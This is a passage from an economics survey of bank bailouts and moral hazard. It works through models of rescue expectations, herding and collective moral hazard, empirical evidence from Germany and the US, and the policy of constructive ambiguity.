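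The result reverses if the authority also rescues firms whose own plans fail. The owners then take the risky plan in the second year, which is worth 0.8 × 10.4 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.92 to them. That makes survival more valuable, but a failure this year now leaves them with 8, which takes 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 off the safe plan's lead. The lead falls to 0.99, compared with 1.84 if there were no rescue. So the value effect outweighs moral hazard if the authority rescues firms only from events they could not influence, but moral hazard outweighs the value effect if the authority cannot or will not make that distinction.

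In one respect this distinction is easier to draw than the one between illiquid and insolvent firms, because anyone can observe a recession. But firms choose how exposed they are to recessions. A bank that lends to builders will lose more in a recession than one that lends to hospitals, and a promise of help in every recession gives it less reason to limit that exposure.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski apply a similar idea to contagion, where the failure of one bank brings down others. They compare a bank to the owner of a flat, who gains little from fireproofing it if the rest of the building is likely to burn down. A fire brigade that can save the building makes the owner's precautions worthwhile, whereas a fire brigade may make people in detached houses careless.

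Their model has two banks. If one fails, the failure spreads to the other with probability *α*, unless the authority rescues the failing bank in time. Rescued owners keep a fraction *δ* of what they would have earned by succeeding. Let *q* be the other bank's probability of success. If the other bank's behaviour stays the same, a higher chance of rescue makes a bank more careful when

*α*(1 − *q*) > *δ*.

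The left side is the danger from the neighbour, which a rescue removes. The right side is the share of their payoff the owners would keep after their own failure. In the running example they would keep 8 out of a possible 10, so *δ* is 0.8. A neighbour following the risky plan fails with probability 0.2, so even if every failure spread, the left side would be only 0.2. The promise of a rescue would therefore make the owners more careful only if they kept less than a fifth of their payoff.

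The two banks also respond to each other, since each has more reason for care when its neighbour is careful. Allowing for this, Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski find that the promise of a rescue makes both banks safer if *α* is above

*α*∗ = *cδ* / (*c* − (1 − *δ*)*V*),

where *V* is what the owners earn from success and *c* measures how quickly the cost of checking borrowers rises. If *V* is four fifths of *c*, owners who would keep a tenth of their payoff become more careful when failures spread more than 36% of the time. For owners who would keep eight tenths, the figure is 95%.

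A promised rescue makes banks take fewer precautions against contagion, such as lending less to one another. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski show that their result still holds if these precautions are expensive enough. They think the result applies best to a banking system close to a crisis, in a country whose procedures leave the owners of a failed bank with very little.

A promise to rescue banks can also be time-inconsistent. An authority might promise to rescue any bank that fails, because the promise makes all banks more careful if they believe it. But when one bank fails on its own, the authority may find it cheaper not to rescue it. If banks expect help only when many of them fail at once, the promise no longer makes them more careful, and they have a reason to fail together.

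### Too many to fail

In *Too many to fail* (2007), Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that authorities do treat banks in this way and that banks respond by taking the same risks as one another. They set out the mechanism for any number of banks in a companion paper, *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007).

When one or two banks fail, the others have enough cash to buy their loans at full value. The authority uses the proceeds to help repay insured depositors and has no reason to keep the failed banks open. Each further failure puts more loans up for sale and leaves fewer banks to buy them, until the survivors' cash runs out and a fire sale begins. If prices drop far enough, investors from outside banking buy the loans and manage them less well than a bank would. To avoid this, the authority lets some of the failed banks continue under their existing owners.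 A survey of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002, cited by Acharya and Yorulmazer, fits this account. Authorities usually found a private solution when a single bank failed, but in a general crisis they gave support and guarantees, and creditors rarely lost money.

The incentive to take the same risks does not require anyone to take more risk than before. Suppose that two firms both follow the safe plan, and that the authority rescues them only if both fail, because a survivor could take over a single failed firm. If they work in unrelated industries, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or once in 400 years. If they work in the same industry and a single event ruins both, it happens once in 20 years. Let *g* be the profit that a surviving firm makes by buying the other's assets cheaply. To its owners, a firm in a separate industry is worth

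9.5 + 0.0025 × 8 + 0.0475*g*,

and a firm in the shared industry is worth 9.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9. The shared industry is better for them whenever *g* is less than 8, which is their retained value *R*. They will therefore seek each other's company if being rescued together pays more than surviving alone. Where several survivors compete for one failed firm, they bid its price up until *g* is close to zero, so the condition is not hard to meet.

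Each firm still fails only once in 20 years, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong, even though a joint failure has become twenty times as likely. Because the firms now fail only together, their owners can be sure of a rescue. The owners prefer the risky plan once the chance of a rescue reaches 58%, so they now prefer it, provided that they can take that risk together as well.

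Acharya and Yorulmazer conclude that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones. This is plausible, since a very large bank can hope for a rescue even if it fails alone, while a small one needs many others to fail with it. This also makes herding harder to regulate, because rules that apply only to the largest banks would not cover the small ones.

An authority could discourage herding by taking most of the owners' shares in every rescue, so that *R* falls below *g*. Acharya and Yorulmazer see a limit to this, because the rescued banks in their model keep the same owners, who may run them badly if left with too small a share of the profits. They prefer that the authority lend to the surviving banks so that these can buy the failed ones. This has the same public cost as a bailout, and the failed banks' loans are managed equally well. But the help goes only to banks that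 stay solvent while others fail, so a bank can hope to benefit only if its risks differ from those of the banks that fail. The remedy does little once nearly every bank has failed, because too few survive to buy the rest.

Wagner and Zeng (2024), in *Too-Many-To-Fail and the Design of Bailout Regimes*, would keep bailouts but change who receives them. In their model, some types of project earn more than others, and each type fails at a different time. Society does best if banks do not crowd into the better type, because their joint failure would be too costly. When too many banks fail, the authority rescues some of them. If it picks them at random, banks crowd into the better type partly because failures there come with a greater chance of rescue. Wagner and Zeng propose assigning every bank to a group in advance, with one type of project for each group. When a type of project fails, the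 authority rescues only members of the group assigned to it, so a bank that switches to the popular type does not improve its chance of rescue.

The authority would find this rule much easier to keep than a promise never to rescue anyone. It rescues as many banks as it would have done anyway, so it has no financial reason to break the rule later. But it must refuse one bank while rescuing another that looks just the same, and where the two choices cost society equally, it could easily favor the bank with political connections of the sort that Faccio and colleagues studied. Wagner and Zeng suggest dividing the banks between two regulators if a single authority cannot discriminate openly. A regulator whose other banks are healthy has little reason to rescue one that invested in the wrong projects. However, it also ignores how its rescues affect the other regulator's banks.

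### Support that reaches everyone

Some forms of support cannot be limited to particular firms. When a central bank cuts interest rates in a crisis, it helps every bank that needs to borrow, but it also distorts saving and borrowing throughout the economy. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2009; final version 2012) observe that this distortion is about as harmful however many banks are in trouble, so it is worth accepting to save most banks but not to save a few. A bank can therefore expect help only if it takes the same risks as the others. They call this *collective moral hazard*, and they open the paper with a remark that Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, made in the summer of 2007: "As long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance."

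Banks in their model decide how much to invest and how much cash to keep for a crisis. In a crisis they need new money to keep their investments going, and they can borrow against only part of what those investments will earn. A lower interest rate lets them borrow more against the same earnings, so a bank that expects low rates keeps less cash and invests more. If its own funds are *A*, it invests

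*A* / (1 + *πr* − *b*),

where *π* is the probability of a crisis, *r* is what the bank expects to repay in a crisis for each unit it borrows, and *b* is the part of the earnings on each unit invested that it can promise to lenders. Without intervention, *r* is 1. Suppose that *π* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6. A bank that expects the central bank to leave rates alone invests 1.67 times its own funds and sets aside 0.4 in cash for each unit. If it expects *r* to fall to 0.6, an exaggerated cut, it invests 1.92 times its own funds and sets nothing aside.

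The central bank decides whether to cut interest rates after the crisis arrives. If the banks have cash, a cut would save nobody, so it leaves rates alone. If they have none, it cuts, because otherwise they would all have to give up investments at once. Either expectation about rates can prove correct, because banks decide how much cash to hold based on what they expect. Farhi and Tirole prove that the cautious outcome, which the central bank would choose if it could bind itself, is always possible. The other outcome is also possible if refusing help would do more harm than the distortion caused by a rate cut.

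The rescue game has the same two outcomes if we add a second firm. Suppose the authority can help only by cutting interest rates, which costs society a fixed 30 on top of the usual 10 for each firm it saves. Saving one firm would cost 40, more than the 30 lost if it collapsed. Saving two would cost 50, less than the 60 lost if both collapsed. The authority therefore acts only if both fail. Suppose a severe slump, with probability 0.05, ruins both firms whatever their plans, and a milder slump, with probability 0.15, ruins only firms that follow the risky plan. The table gives the value of each combination of plans to the owners of firm A, then firm B.

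| | Firm B safe | Firm B risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A safe** | 9.9, 9.9 | 9.9, 9.2 |
| **Firm A risky** | 9.2, 9.9 | 10.4, 10.4 |

If firm B is safe, firm A does best by being safe too. The risky plan would add failures only in mild slumps, when firm A would fail alone and get no help. Its owners would have 9.2 instead of 9.9, the same loss of 0.7 as if rescues did not exist. If both firms are risky, both fail in a mild slump and the authority has to act. So when firm B is risky, firm A gets 10.4 from the risky plan and 9.9 from the safe one. When both firms make the same choice, neither gains by switching alone. The expected cost to society is 2.5 when both are safe and 10 when both are risky.

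Firm A's choice depends on what it expects firm B to do. If A thinks B will take the risky plan with probability *m*, the risky plan is worth 9.2 + 1.2*m* to A, which is more than 9.9 once *m* passes 0.58, the same threshold as *p*∗. The authority's behaviour is entirely predictable in this version of the game, so A's uncertainty about a rescue comes from its uncertainty about B's choice.

The owners of both firms prefer the risky outcome, and they can reach it without a secret agreement because each only has to see what the other is doing. They can also reach it when only one firm's managers understand the game. Farhi and Tirole point out that some banks may take on too much risk by mistake, or to get around a regulation, which gives better-informed banks a reason to copy them. If firm B's managers have misjudged their plan and firm A's managers know it, firm A should still take the risky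 plan.

Banks in Farhi and Tirole's model also choose to be exposed to the same shocks, because a bank that expects a general rescue prefers to be in trouble when the others are. Finance theory usually predicts the opposite, that a firm would like to do well when others are doing badly, since money is scarce then and worth more.

Banks can copy each other's risk-taking even when they don't expect a rescue. In Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski's model, a bank takes more risk when its neighbour does, even if no authority exists to rescue it, because the neighbour's failure may ruin it however careful it is. Seeing banks become riskier together is therefore not enough to tell whether they are counting on help or have given up on protecting themselves.

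Lowering *R* below 4.67 would remove the risky outcome from the table, just as it removes the temptation for a single firm. But an interest rate cut comes without conditions, so an authority cannot use it to take anyone's shares. Paying individual banks directly would allow such terms and avoid distorting interest rates for everyone else. Farhi and Tirole find that the authority would still cut rates even if it could make such payments. It cannot tell exactly which banks need money, so some payments would go to banks that do not need it, whereas low rates mainly benefit banks that have to borrow. In the most severe crises the authority uses both payments and rate cuts, and banks still gain from taking the same risks as one another.

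## What studies of banks have measured

In theory, expecting a rescue can make a bank either more reckless or more careful, so researchers have to measure the direction of the effect as well as its size. They can't measure either by comparing rescued banks with other banks. A rescued bank was already in trouble, through bad decisions or bad luck, so it would look riskier than the others even if its owners had never expected help.

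Researchers also cannot directly observe *p*, the chance that owners and lenders give to a rescue and act on. Even a bank that has never received aid may have counted on it for years. Researchers therefore look for something that changes the prospect of a rescue for reasons unrelated to the bank's own risks, or they infer lenders' expectations from the prices of bank debt and shares.

### Local politics and rescues in Germany

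Germany had more than 3,000 banks in the 1990s, and the decision to save a troubled one depended partly on its region. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) uses official records from 1995 to 2006 of distressed banks, meaning those that supervisors thought could not survive without support. An earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), reports that 8% of banks were distressed in an average year. About three quarters of them received new capital, and the rest merged with another bank. The capital came from the banking associations' insurance funds rather than a government budget, but the temptation to take risks is similar because someone else bears part of the loss.

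Dam and Koetter proceed in two steps. They first look at the distressed banks and estimate how the chance of receiving capital depended on a bank's own characteristics, *X*, and on regional conditions, *Z*, such as local politics and the way authorities had treated earlier cases:

*p* = Φ(*αX* + *βZ*).

Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With this equation they can calculate an expected chance of rescue for every bank, including sound ones. They then estimate whether banks with a higher *p* were more likely to become distressed:

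probability of distress = Φ(*γp* + *κX*).

A large bank might take more risk because of its business, measured by *κ*, or because it expects help, measured by *γ*. Moral hazard therefore appears as a positive *γ*.

They find that raising *p* from one standard deviation below the average to one above it increases the probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. In the earlier version, each additional percentage point of *p* adds about 0.07 percentage points to the probability of distress. Supervisors limit how much risk real banks can take, so this response is much weaker than in the rescue game, where owners who become sure of a rescue raise their chance of failure from 5% to 20%.

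The method works only if the regional conditions affect rescues without affecting risk directly. Politicians who are generous with rescues might also press local banks to make bad loans, and *γ* would then include some of the damage from those loans. Bian, Haselmann and colleagues (2020), in *The Political Economy of Decentralization*, provide some support for the assumption in the case of election timing. They found that county politicians were 30% less likely to rescue a savings bank in the year before an election, while distress did not follow the electoral cycle. Dam and Koetter must also assume that every bank that received capital would otherwise have failed.

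Supervisors had often intervened at these banks, so Dam and Koetter could test which interventions weaken the effect. Measures aimed at managers, such as dismissal, reduced the extra risk that banks took when rescue was more likely. Penalties on the bank reduced it less. Warnings and restrictions on a bank's business did not significantly reduce moral hazard, although they may have reduced risk for other reasons.

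### Ending a state guarantee

Until 2001 the German state guaranteed the debts of the country's savings banks. It gave up the guarantees after a lawsuit, rather than because the banks had become safer or riskier. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) compared the banks' lending before and after the change, using records that matched banks to their borrowers.

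The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. Gropp and colleagues report that the average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health that is higher for safer firms, rose by 7.5%. The average loan shrank by 17.2%, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest. In the version published in 2014, they also looked at German banks that the guarantee had never covered and found none of these effects, so a general change in the German economy is unlikely to explain them.

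Higher funding costs could explain part of the change. A bank that pays more to borrow will charge more and lend less, even if its attitude to risk has not changed. Funding costs explain less easily why the savings banks dropped their riskiest customers, who could have paid the highest rates. But because of them, it is uncertain how much of the 17.2% fall in loan size reflects a reduction in moral hazard.

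*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* finds, by contrast, that savings banks took more risk after the same reform. Their borrowing costs rose because the *Landesbanken*, large regional banks in the same public network, had lost their own guarantees and passed on some of the cost, not because lenders had begun to watch the savings banks more closely. Higher costs made the savings banks' future business less valuable, which is the value effect from Levy Yeyati and Cordella's model working in reverse.

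The timing of the reform makes the disagreement harder to settle. Christa Hainz of the Ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, describes how the authorities announced the end of the Landesbanken's guarantees in July 2001 but let them issue guaranteed bonds until 2005. A bank that knows it will soon lose its guarantee has less future profit to protect, and while its lenders are still protected, it has very little reason to be cautious. Comparing lending before and after 2001 therefore does not cleanly separate a period with guarantees from one without them.

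### American banks that received public capital

In the autumn of 2008 the US government set up the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which put public capital into more than 700 firms. Most banks had to apply. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, collected the applications by hand so they could compare banks that received the money with applicants that did not. This comparison is much better than one between rescued banks and all others, because every applicant wanted help.

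The banks that received capital then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. In the published version of their paper (2014), Duchin and Sosyura add that most of the shift took place within asset classes. The usual capital ratios treat assets in the same class much alike, so a bank can replace a safer business loan with a speculative one and report the same ratio. The public money had raised these banks' capital, which made them look safer to regulators, but their shares became more volatile and their risk of default grew.

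One measure of the net effect is a bank's *beta*, the percentage by which its shares tend to move when the stock market moves by 1%. In slides on an early version of the study, the beta of TARP banks rises from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. New capital alone should have lowered beta, since a bank with less debt has steadier shares. Banks with weaker boards increased their risks more.

The officials who approved the applications did not choose banks at random, and may have picked ones that were about to expand their lending anyway. The study also measures what banks did after they received the money, which is related to but different from the risk they take beforehand because they expect a rescue. Esade's *Risky business* points out, in an account of later research by Del Viva and co-authors, that the study leaves out the largest banks. Del Viva and co-authors followed banks from 1980 to 2014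 and found that the shares of rescued banks came to resemble lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain, a pattern that would appeal to owners who can leave the worst losses to somebody else.

The effect on lenders was less general. In *TARP and market discipline*, Forssbæck and Nielsen (2016) studied the subordinated debt of 123 American bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013. This debt is repaid only after a bank's other debts, so it ought to be sensitive to risk. Lenders charged riskier banks more. A higher chance of a bailout weakened this relationship in the full sample, but the effect was temporary and disappeared when Forssbæck and Nielsen left out the largest banks. Lenders to ordinary American banks apparently did not conclude from TARP that the government would protect them next time.

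### What prices reveal about expectations

Investors put money on their expectations every day, so prices offer a more direct view of *p* than a bank's behaviour does. The extra interest that lenders demand above the safe rate, called the *spread*, is roughly

spread ≈ probability of failure × (1 − *p*) × loss without a rescue.

Because rescues mostly benefit creditors, researchers can estimate a bank's probability of failure from its share price and options on its shares, then use its spread to calculate how much lenders expect to lose if it fails. If the spread is 1% and the options imply a 4% chance of failure, lenders expect to lose a quarter of their money in a failure. They may see no chance of a rescue and expect to lose a quarter, or see an even chance of a rescue and expect to lose half without one. To tell which, researchers need a model of what a failed bank's assets would sell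 for, or a method that doesn't depend on that value.

Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, take the second approach. When a bank loses value, both its shares and its debt fall, and the debt of a riskier bank should react more strongly relative to its shares. If creditors expect a rescue with probability *p*, this relative reaction is multiplied by 1 − *p*. They measured the relationship at large American financial firms before the crisis, then checked whether it weakened after particular events.

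The link between debt prices and risk weakened after March 2008, when the US central bank helped JP Morgan take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. It weakened only for investment banks and the largest institutions, the firms for which Bear Stearns was the closest precedent. That September the authorities let Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, go bankrupt, partly to restore market discipline, but debt prices then stopped reflecting differences in risk almost entirely. Hett and Schmidt found no such change among companies outside finance.

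Creditors had seen the authorities refuse only one rescue, Lehman's, before they rescued the insurer AIG and introduced TARP within weeks. Prices cannot show how creditors would have interpreted Lehman's bankruptcy if the authorities had kept refusing rescues. It is plausible that creditors concluded from the turmoil itself that no government would refuse such a rescue again.

The erosion did not last. In the final version (2017), which follows prices for longer, expectations of a rescue peak after Lehman's collapse and return to their pre-crisis level once the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law, was in place in 2010. Goethe University's *The Erosion of Market Discipline During the Financial Crisis* reports that these expectations also differed by type of firm. Investors saw almost no risk in the debt of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and they expected help for systemically important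 banks more than for investment banks.

Option prices give evidence on a guarantee for banks as a group. A *put option* on a share is insurance against a fall in its price. An investor can buy puts on each bank separately or one put on an index of the whole sector. The separate puts cost more, because one of them pays out whenever a single bank collapses, even if the others are doing well. In a general crisis bank shares fall together, so the two prices should move closer. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, found that the gap instead grew to four times its 2003 to 2007 level. In an earlier version of the paper, it rose from 0.8 to 3.8 cents per dollar insured.

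Investors who expect a collective government guarantee of the banking sector, but not of every bank in it, will pay much less for insurance on the sector as a whole than for separate insurance on each bank. For example, two banks might each have shares worth 10, with insurance that covers losses beyond half their value. If both banks become worthless, two separate policies pay 5 each and a joint policy on the pair pays the same total, 10. If the government always saves one of the two and the other becomes worthless, the separate policy on the failed bank still pays 5, but the pair has lost only half its value, so the joint policy pays nothing.

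This is the kind of rescue policy that Acharya and Yorulmazer described. In a 2011 working paper, Kelly and colleagues attributed as much as half of the financial sector's market value during the crisis to the guarantee. That figure depends heavily on their model of financial disasters, and options of this kind can also be mispriced in a panic, when few dealers can trade. The finding that the gap widened is more secure, because shares were moving together more closely at the time, which should have narrowed it.

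### Big banks after 2008

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, studied whether the reforms after the crisis changed creditors' expectations of a rescue. They combined the accounts of six of the largest American banks with the prices of their debt, shares and options. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), creditors before the crisis saw about a 5% chance that the government would not rescue such a bank if it became insolvent. That figure rose to around 10% after the crisis and later to as much as 20%. On average, creditors still considered a rescue about 87% likely.

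Lenders lose money only when there is no rescue, and as the chance of a rescue fell from 95% to 87%, the chance of no rescue rose from 5% to 13%, or 2.6 times its earlier level. Berndt and colleagues accordingly find that, for a given risk of insolvency, the banks paid roughly 2.7 times as much as before to borrow from professional investors.

The table shows the interest rate that lenders need under each plan in the example, using the same probabilities, if they can see which plan the firm follows.

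| Lenders' view of a rescue | Safe plan | Risky plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| 95% likely | 4.3% | 5.1% | 0.8 points |
| 80% likely | 5.1% | 8.3% | 3.3 points |
| Impossible | 9.5% | 30.0% | 20.5 points |

When the chance of a rescue falls from 95% to 80%, the penalty for choosing the risky plan quadruples, but it is still less than a sixth of what unprotected lenders would charge. For owners who expect to lose everything in a failure, the safe plan's lead grows only from 0.76 to 0.95, compared with 2.26 if lenders had no protection. Borrowing costs can therefore rise by a large percentage and still do little to discourage risk-taking.

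The fall in these probabilities is more certain than their level. In *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note on a 2020 version of the same study, Duffie put the pre-crisis probability of a rescue at 0.65 rather than 0.95, but both versions find a marked decline after the crisis. A review by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, concluded that every attempt to measure the cost of "too big to fail" had potential weaknesses in its method, but that the reforms had reduced the expectation of rescue without ending it.

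Higher spreads could mean either that banks have become weaker or that creditors have less faith in a rescue. Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, observes that these explanations have opposite implications for the risk of failure. If a bank's assets deteriorate, its spread and its chance of failing rise together. If creditors lose faith in a rescue, debt becomes more expensive, so the bank borrows less and becomes less likely to fail even as its spread rises. After 2010, spreads at American banks stayed high while the probability of failure implied by share options returned to its earlier level. Creditors' expected loss in a failure had risen from 11% of their money to 21%.

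Falasconi fits a model to these movements. The average spread of large American banks was 0.34 percentage points higher after 2010 than before 2008. He estimates that lower expectations of a rescue added 0.28 points and weaker assets added 0.18, while stricter capital rules subtracted about 0.12. He also estimates that creditors put the chance of a rescue at 94% before the crisis and 75% after Dodd-Frank. It stayed there until 2013, then rose slowly to about 85%.

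Banks' debt also fell by about 3 percentage points relative to their assets. In the model, lower expectations of a rescue account for half of that fall, slightly more than the new capital rules do. Cordella and colleagues' theory predicts an effect in this direction, but the split comes from the model rather than from a comparison of banks that expected help with banks that did not, so its accuracy depends on how well the model describes the way banks choose their debt.

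Falasconi estimates that the chance of a rescue fell when Lehman collapsed, while Hett and Schmidt estimate that it rose to its peak. Falasconi infers expectations of rescue partly from creditors' expected losses, which jumped to around 40% in 2007–09. In a crisis, it is difficult to tell how much of such a jump comes from doubts about rescue and how much from collapsing asset values. Hett and Schmidt's result deserves more weight for the crisis months because they make a comparison with companies outside finance. By 2010, expectations of rescue are well below any crisis peak in all three studies of debt prices, though only Berndt and colleagues and Falasconi find them lower than before the crisis.

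### The bank failures of March 2023

Protecting all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed the same weekend, should have raised expectations again. The deposit insurer estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses those depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDIC's Systemic Risk Exception* (2026).

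The authorities rescued depositors at the two banks but let holders of the banks' unsecured debt take losses. Falasconi reports that creditors' expected losses in a bank failure rose significantly during the turmoil but had fallen back by 2025. Bondholders thus seem to have become less confident of a rescue for a time. Depositors may have become more confident that their own money would be protected, but bond prices would not reflect that. Berndt and colleagues' study does not cover the turmoil, because its data end in 2022, as Berndt told the Australian National University.

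Share prices are suggestive but hard to interpret. Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer (2023) found that Silicon Valley Bank's failure first hurt the share prices of mid-sized banks and then those of nearly all banks except the very largest. The largest banks' shares may have held up because investors expected the government to protect those banks, or because they expected worried depositors to move their money there.

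The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the authorities' actions had probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from banks outside the largest 25 slowed within a week and stabilised the week after, although nobody knows what would have happened without the guarantee. The GAO also warned of moral hazard, but it based that warning on earlier research rather than on a measured change in how banks or depositors behaved after 2023.

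### Direction, size and persistence

The evidence on the direction of the effect is strongest for lenders. Studies using several methods and different securities find that creditors charge less for risk when they expect a rescue. Most studies of the banks' own choices also find that banks take more risk when they expect a rescue. The dispute over the German savings banks is an exception, because ending a permanent guarantee can weaken the value effect as well as the moral hazard. The finding that rescued American banks took more risk is weak evidence about the value effect, because a single injection of capital does not promise an owner years of cheap funding.

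The best estimates suggest that expecting a rescue has a meaningful effect on a bank's decisions but does not dominate them. In Germany, a large difference in expected help raised the probability of distress by about two fifths. Expectations of a rescue at the largest American banks were still high after more than a decade of reform. In the example, owners who keep 8 in a rescue choose the risky plan if they think a rescue is more than 58% likely. Berndt and colleagues' average and Falasconi's lowest post-reform estimate are both well above that threshold, but they describe what creditors expect for themselves, and owners may expect less.

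Expectations of bailouts can also move quickly in both directions. They rose within weeks of a rescue in 2008 and fell within two years once Congress had changed the law. Falasconi's estimates suggest that about half of that fall had reversed by the end of his sample, even though there had been no further rescue of a giant American bank.

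## Constructive ambiguity: how it is meant to work and where it fails

Owners in the rescue game choose the safe plan as long as they think a rescue is less than 58% likely. An authority that cannot convince them it will always refuse could instead try to keep them in doubt. Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recommended this to the US Senate's banking committee on 2 May 1990, in remarks quoted on Wrightson's page *E. Gerald Corrigan*. He said discipline would be better, especially at large institutions, if the authorities kept up what he called "constructive ambiguity" about what they would do, how and when. He knew that people in financial markets dislike uncertainty, and said that was "just the point" of the ambiguity.

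Corrigan also had an argument unrelated to deterrence. Some people wanted a "cookbook" for dealing with troubled institutions, and he thought nobody could write one. Goodfriend and Lacker (1999), in *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending*, partly agree. A central bank's decisions will depend on facts that it learns only later, some of them confidential facts about particular firms, so no advance statement of its policy can be completely clear. The dispute is over whether a central bank should deliberately add to this unavoidable vagueness.

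Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to lend to anybody who brought good security, so the question of whom to help hardly arose. *The IMF and the Lender-of-Last-Resort Function* describes how such support for a whole market became very rare, while loans to individual institutions, often close to insolvency, became much more common. Constructive ambiguity applies to these individual loans, where an official has to choose whom to help.

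Such an official can be vague about whether help will come, when, for which firms and on what terms. Short-term lenders care most about the timing, because they can leave before help arrives. Small firms may be unsure whether they are important enough to be rescued. The terms matter most to owners. Even if they are certain of a rescue, they may avoid the risky plan if they do not know how much they will keep. Suppose the owners in the example think they are equally likely to keep 8 or nothing. They then expect to keep 4 on average, less than the 4.67 they would need to prefer the risky plan.

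Most countries combine clear promises with vague ones. Enoch (1997) observed in *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations* that the scope for ambiguity was already shrinking, but that some remained in how individual institutions were handled.

### Known odds, unknown odds and secret rules

Economists usually model constructive ambiguity as a lottery with known odds. The authority makes it known that it rescues, say, half of all failing firms, chosen at random. People can't predict whether a particular firm will be rescued, but they can still use *p* = 0.5 in their calculations.

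Real authorities never announce the odds of a rescue, so Vinogradov (2010), in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times*, reserves the word "ambiguity" for odds that people do not know. People facing unknown odds have to decide how much weight to give the best case and the worst. Suppose the owners know only that the chance of a rescue is between 30% and 80%. If they weigh the two ends equally, they act as if the chance were 55% and choose the safe plan. If they are a little more hopeful and put 60% of the weight on the better end, they act as if it were 60% and choose the risky plan. The same policy can therefore restrain one owner and encourage another to take risks, and the authority cannot observe how hopeful each owner is.

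Vinogradov cites a 2006 laboratory experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, which suggests that people can be disproportionately afraid of uncertainty. Subjects sometimes valued a lottery at less than its worst prize. Owners who reacted the same way to uncertain rescues would be careful at almost any probability of rescue. But the experiment did not involve bailouts, and Vinogradov does not build on it.

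An authority may also have a fixed rule and keep it secret. Central bankers have argued that banks would exploit a published rule by taking more risk. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, objects that this argument is inconsistent with the usual assumption of rational expectations, since banks that think ahead will work out the rule anyway. Goodfriend and Lacker expect banks to learn the rule by watching what the central bank does. If it speaks vaguely but always lends to a certain kind of firm, markets will eventually ignore its statements and expect it to keep lending to such firms.

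Freixas cites a 1995 survey by Goodhart and Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. An owner who took those figures as the odds would put *p* at 70%, well above the 58% threshold. The survey mixes countries and kinds of bank, so it is a poor guide to any one bank's chances, but it suggests that the authorities did not leave banks in much fear of liquidation.

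Dam and Koetter found that German banks became riskier where a rescue was more likely, which suggests that lowering the odds of a rescue would reduce risk. Such evidence does not quite show the effect of ambiguity, however. To test that, researchers would need to compare banks that face the same odds but differ in how well they know them.

### A lottery in the rescue game

Suppose the authority can make everyone believe that it will draw lots after each failure and rescue the firm with probability *p*. If the owners follow the safe plan, society's expected cost is

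0.05 × (10*p* + 30(1 − *p*)) = 1.5 − *p*.

Under the risky plan, which fails four times as often, the expected cost is 6 − 4*p*. As long as the owners do not change plans, society gains from a higher *p*, because each rescue saves 20. The best lottery therefore sets *p* just under 58%. There, both plans are worth about 9.73 to the owners, who still slightly prefer the safe one, and the expected cost is about 0.92. This is lower than the expected cost of 1.5 under a ban that everybody believes, because the firm is just as careful but more than half of its failures end in a rescue instead of a collapse.

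| Chance of a rescue | Owners' plan | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 1.50 |
| 30% | Safe | 1.20 |
| 50% | Safe | 1.00 |
| Just under 58% | Safe | 0.92 |
| Just over 58% | Risky | 3.67 |
| 75% | Risky | 3.00 |
| Certain | Risky | 2.00 |

The best lottery differs only slightly from the worst one. If the odds of a rescue rise slightly above 58%, the owners take the risk, and the authority still lets 42% of the failures turn into collapses. The cost jumps from 0.92 to 3.67, compared with 2.0 when owners can count on a rescue. An authority that tries to deter risk through uncertainty and narrowly fails would therefore have done better to guarantee the firm openly.

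A sensible authority would leave a margin and set the chance of rescue at, say, 50%, but some owners may still misread the odds. If a fraction *e* of owners wrongly believe that a rescue is more than 58% likely, the average cost is 1 + 3*e*. The lottery costs more than a believed ban if more than one owner in six makes this mistake, and more than a certain rescue if more than one in three does. Mistakes might stay that rare if the authority published the odds, but probably not if every owner had to guess them.

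### Why the authority would ignore the draw

These figures assume that the authority accepts the result of the draw, even though in the example a rescue still saves 20 whatever the result. Goodfriend and Lacker picture a central bank spinning a roulette wheel at every lending decision. To be truly unpredictable, it would sometimes have to lend when it saw no need and sometimes refuse when it thought a loan was essential, and they do not believe it would.

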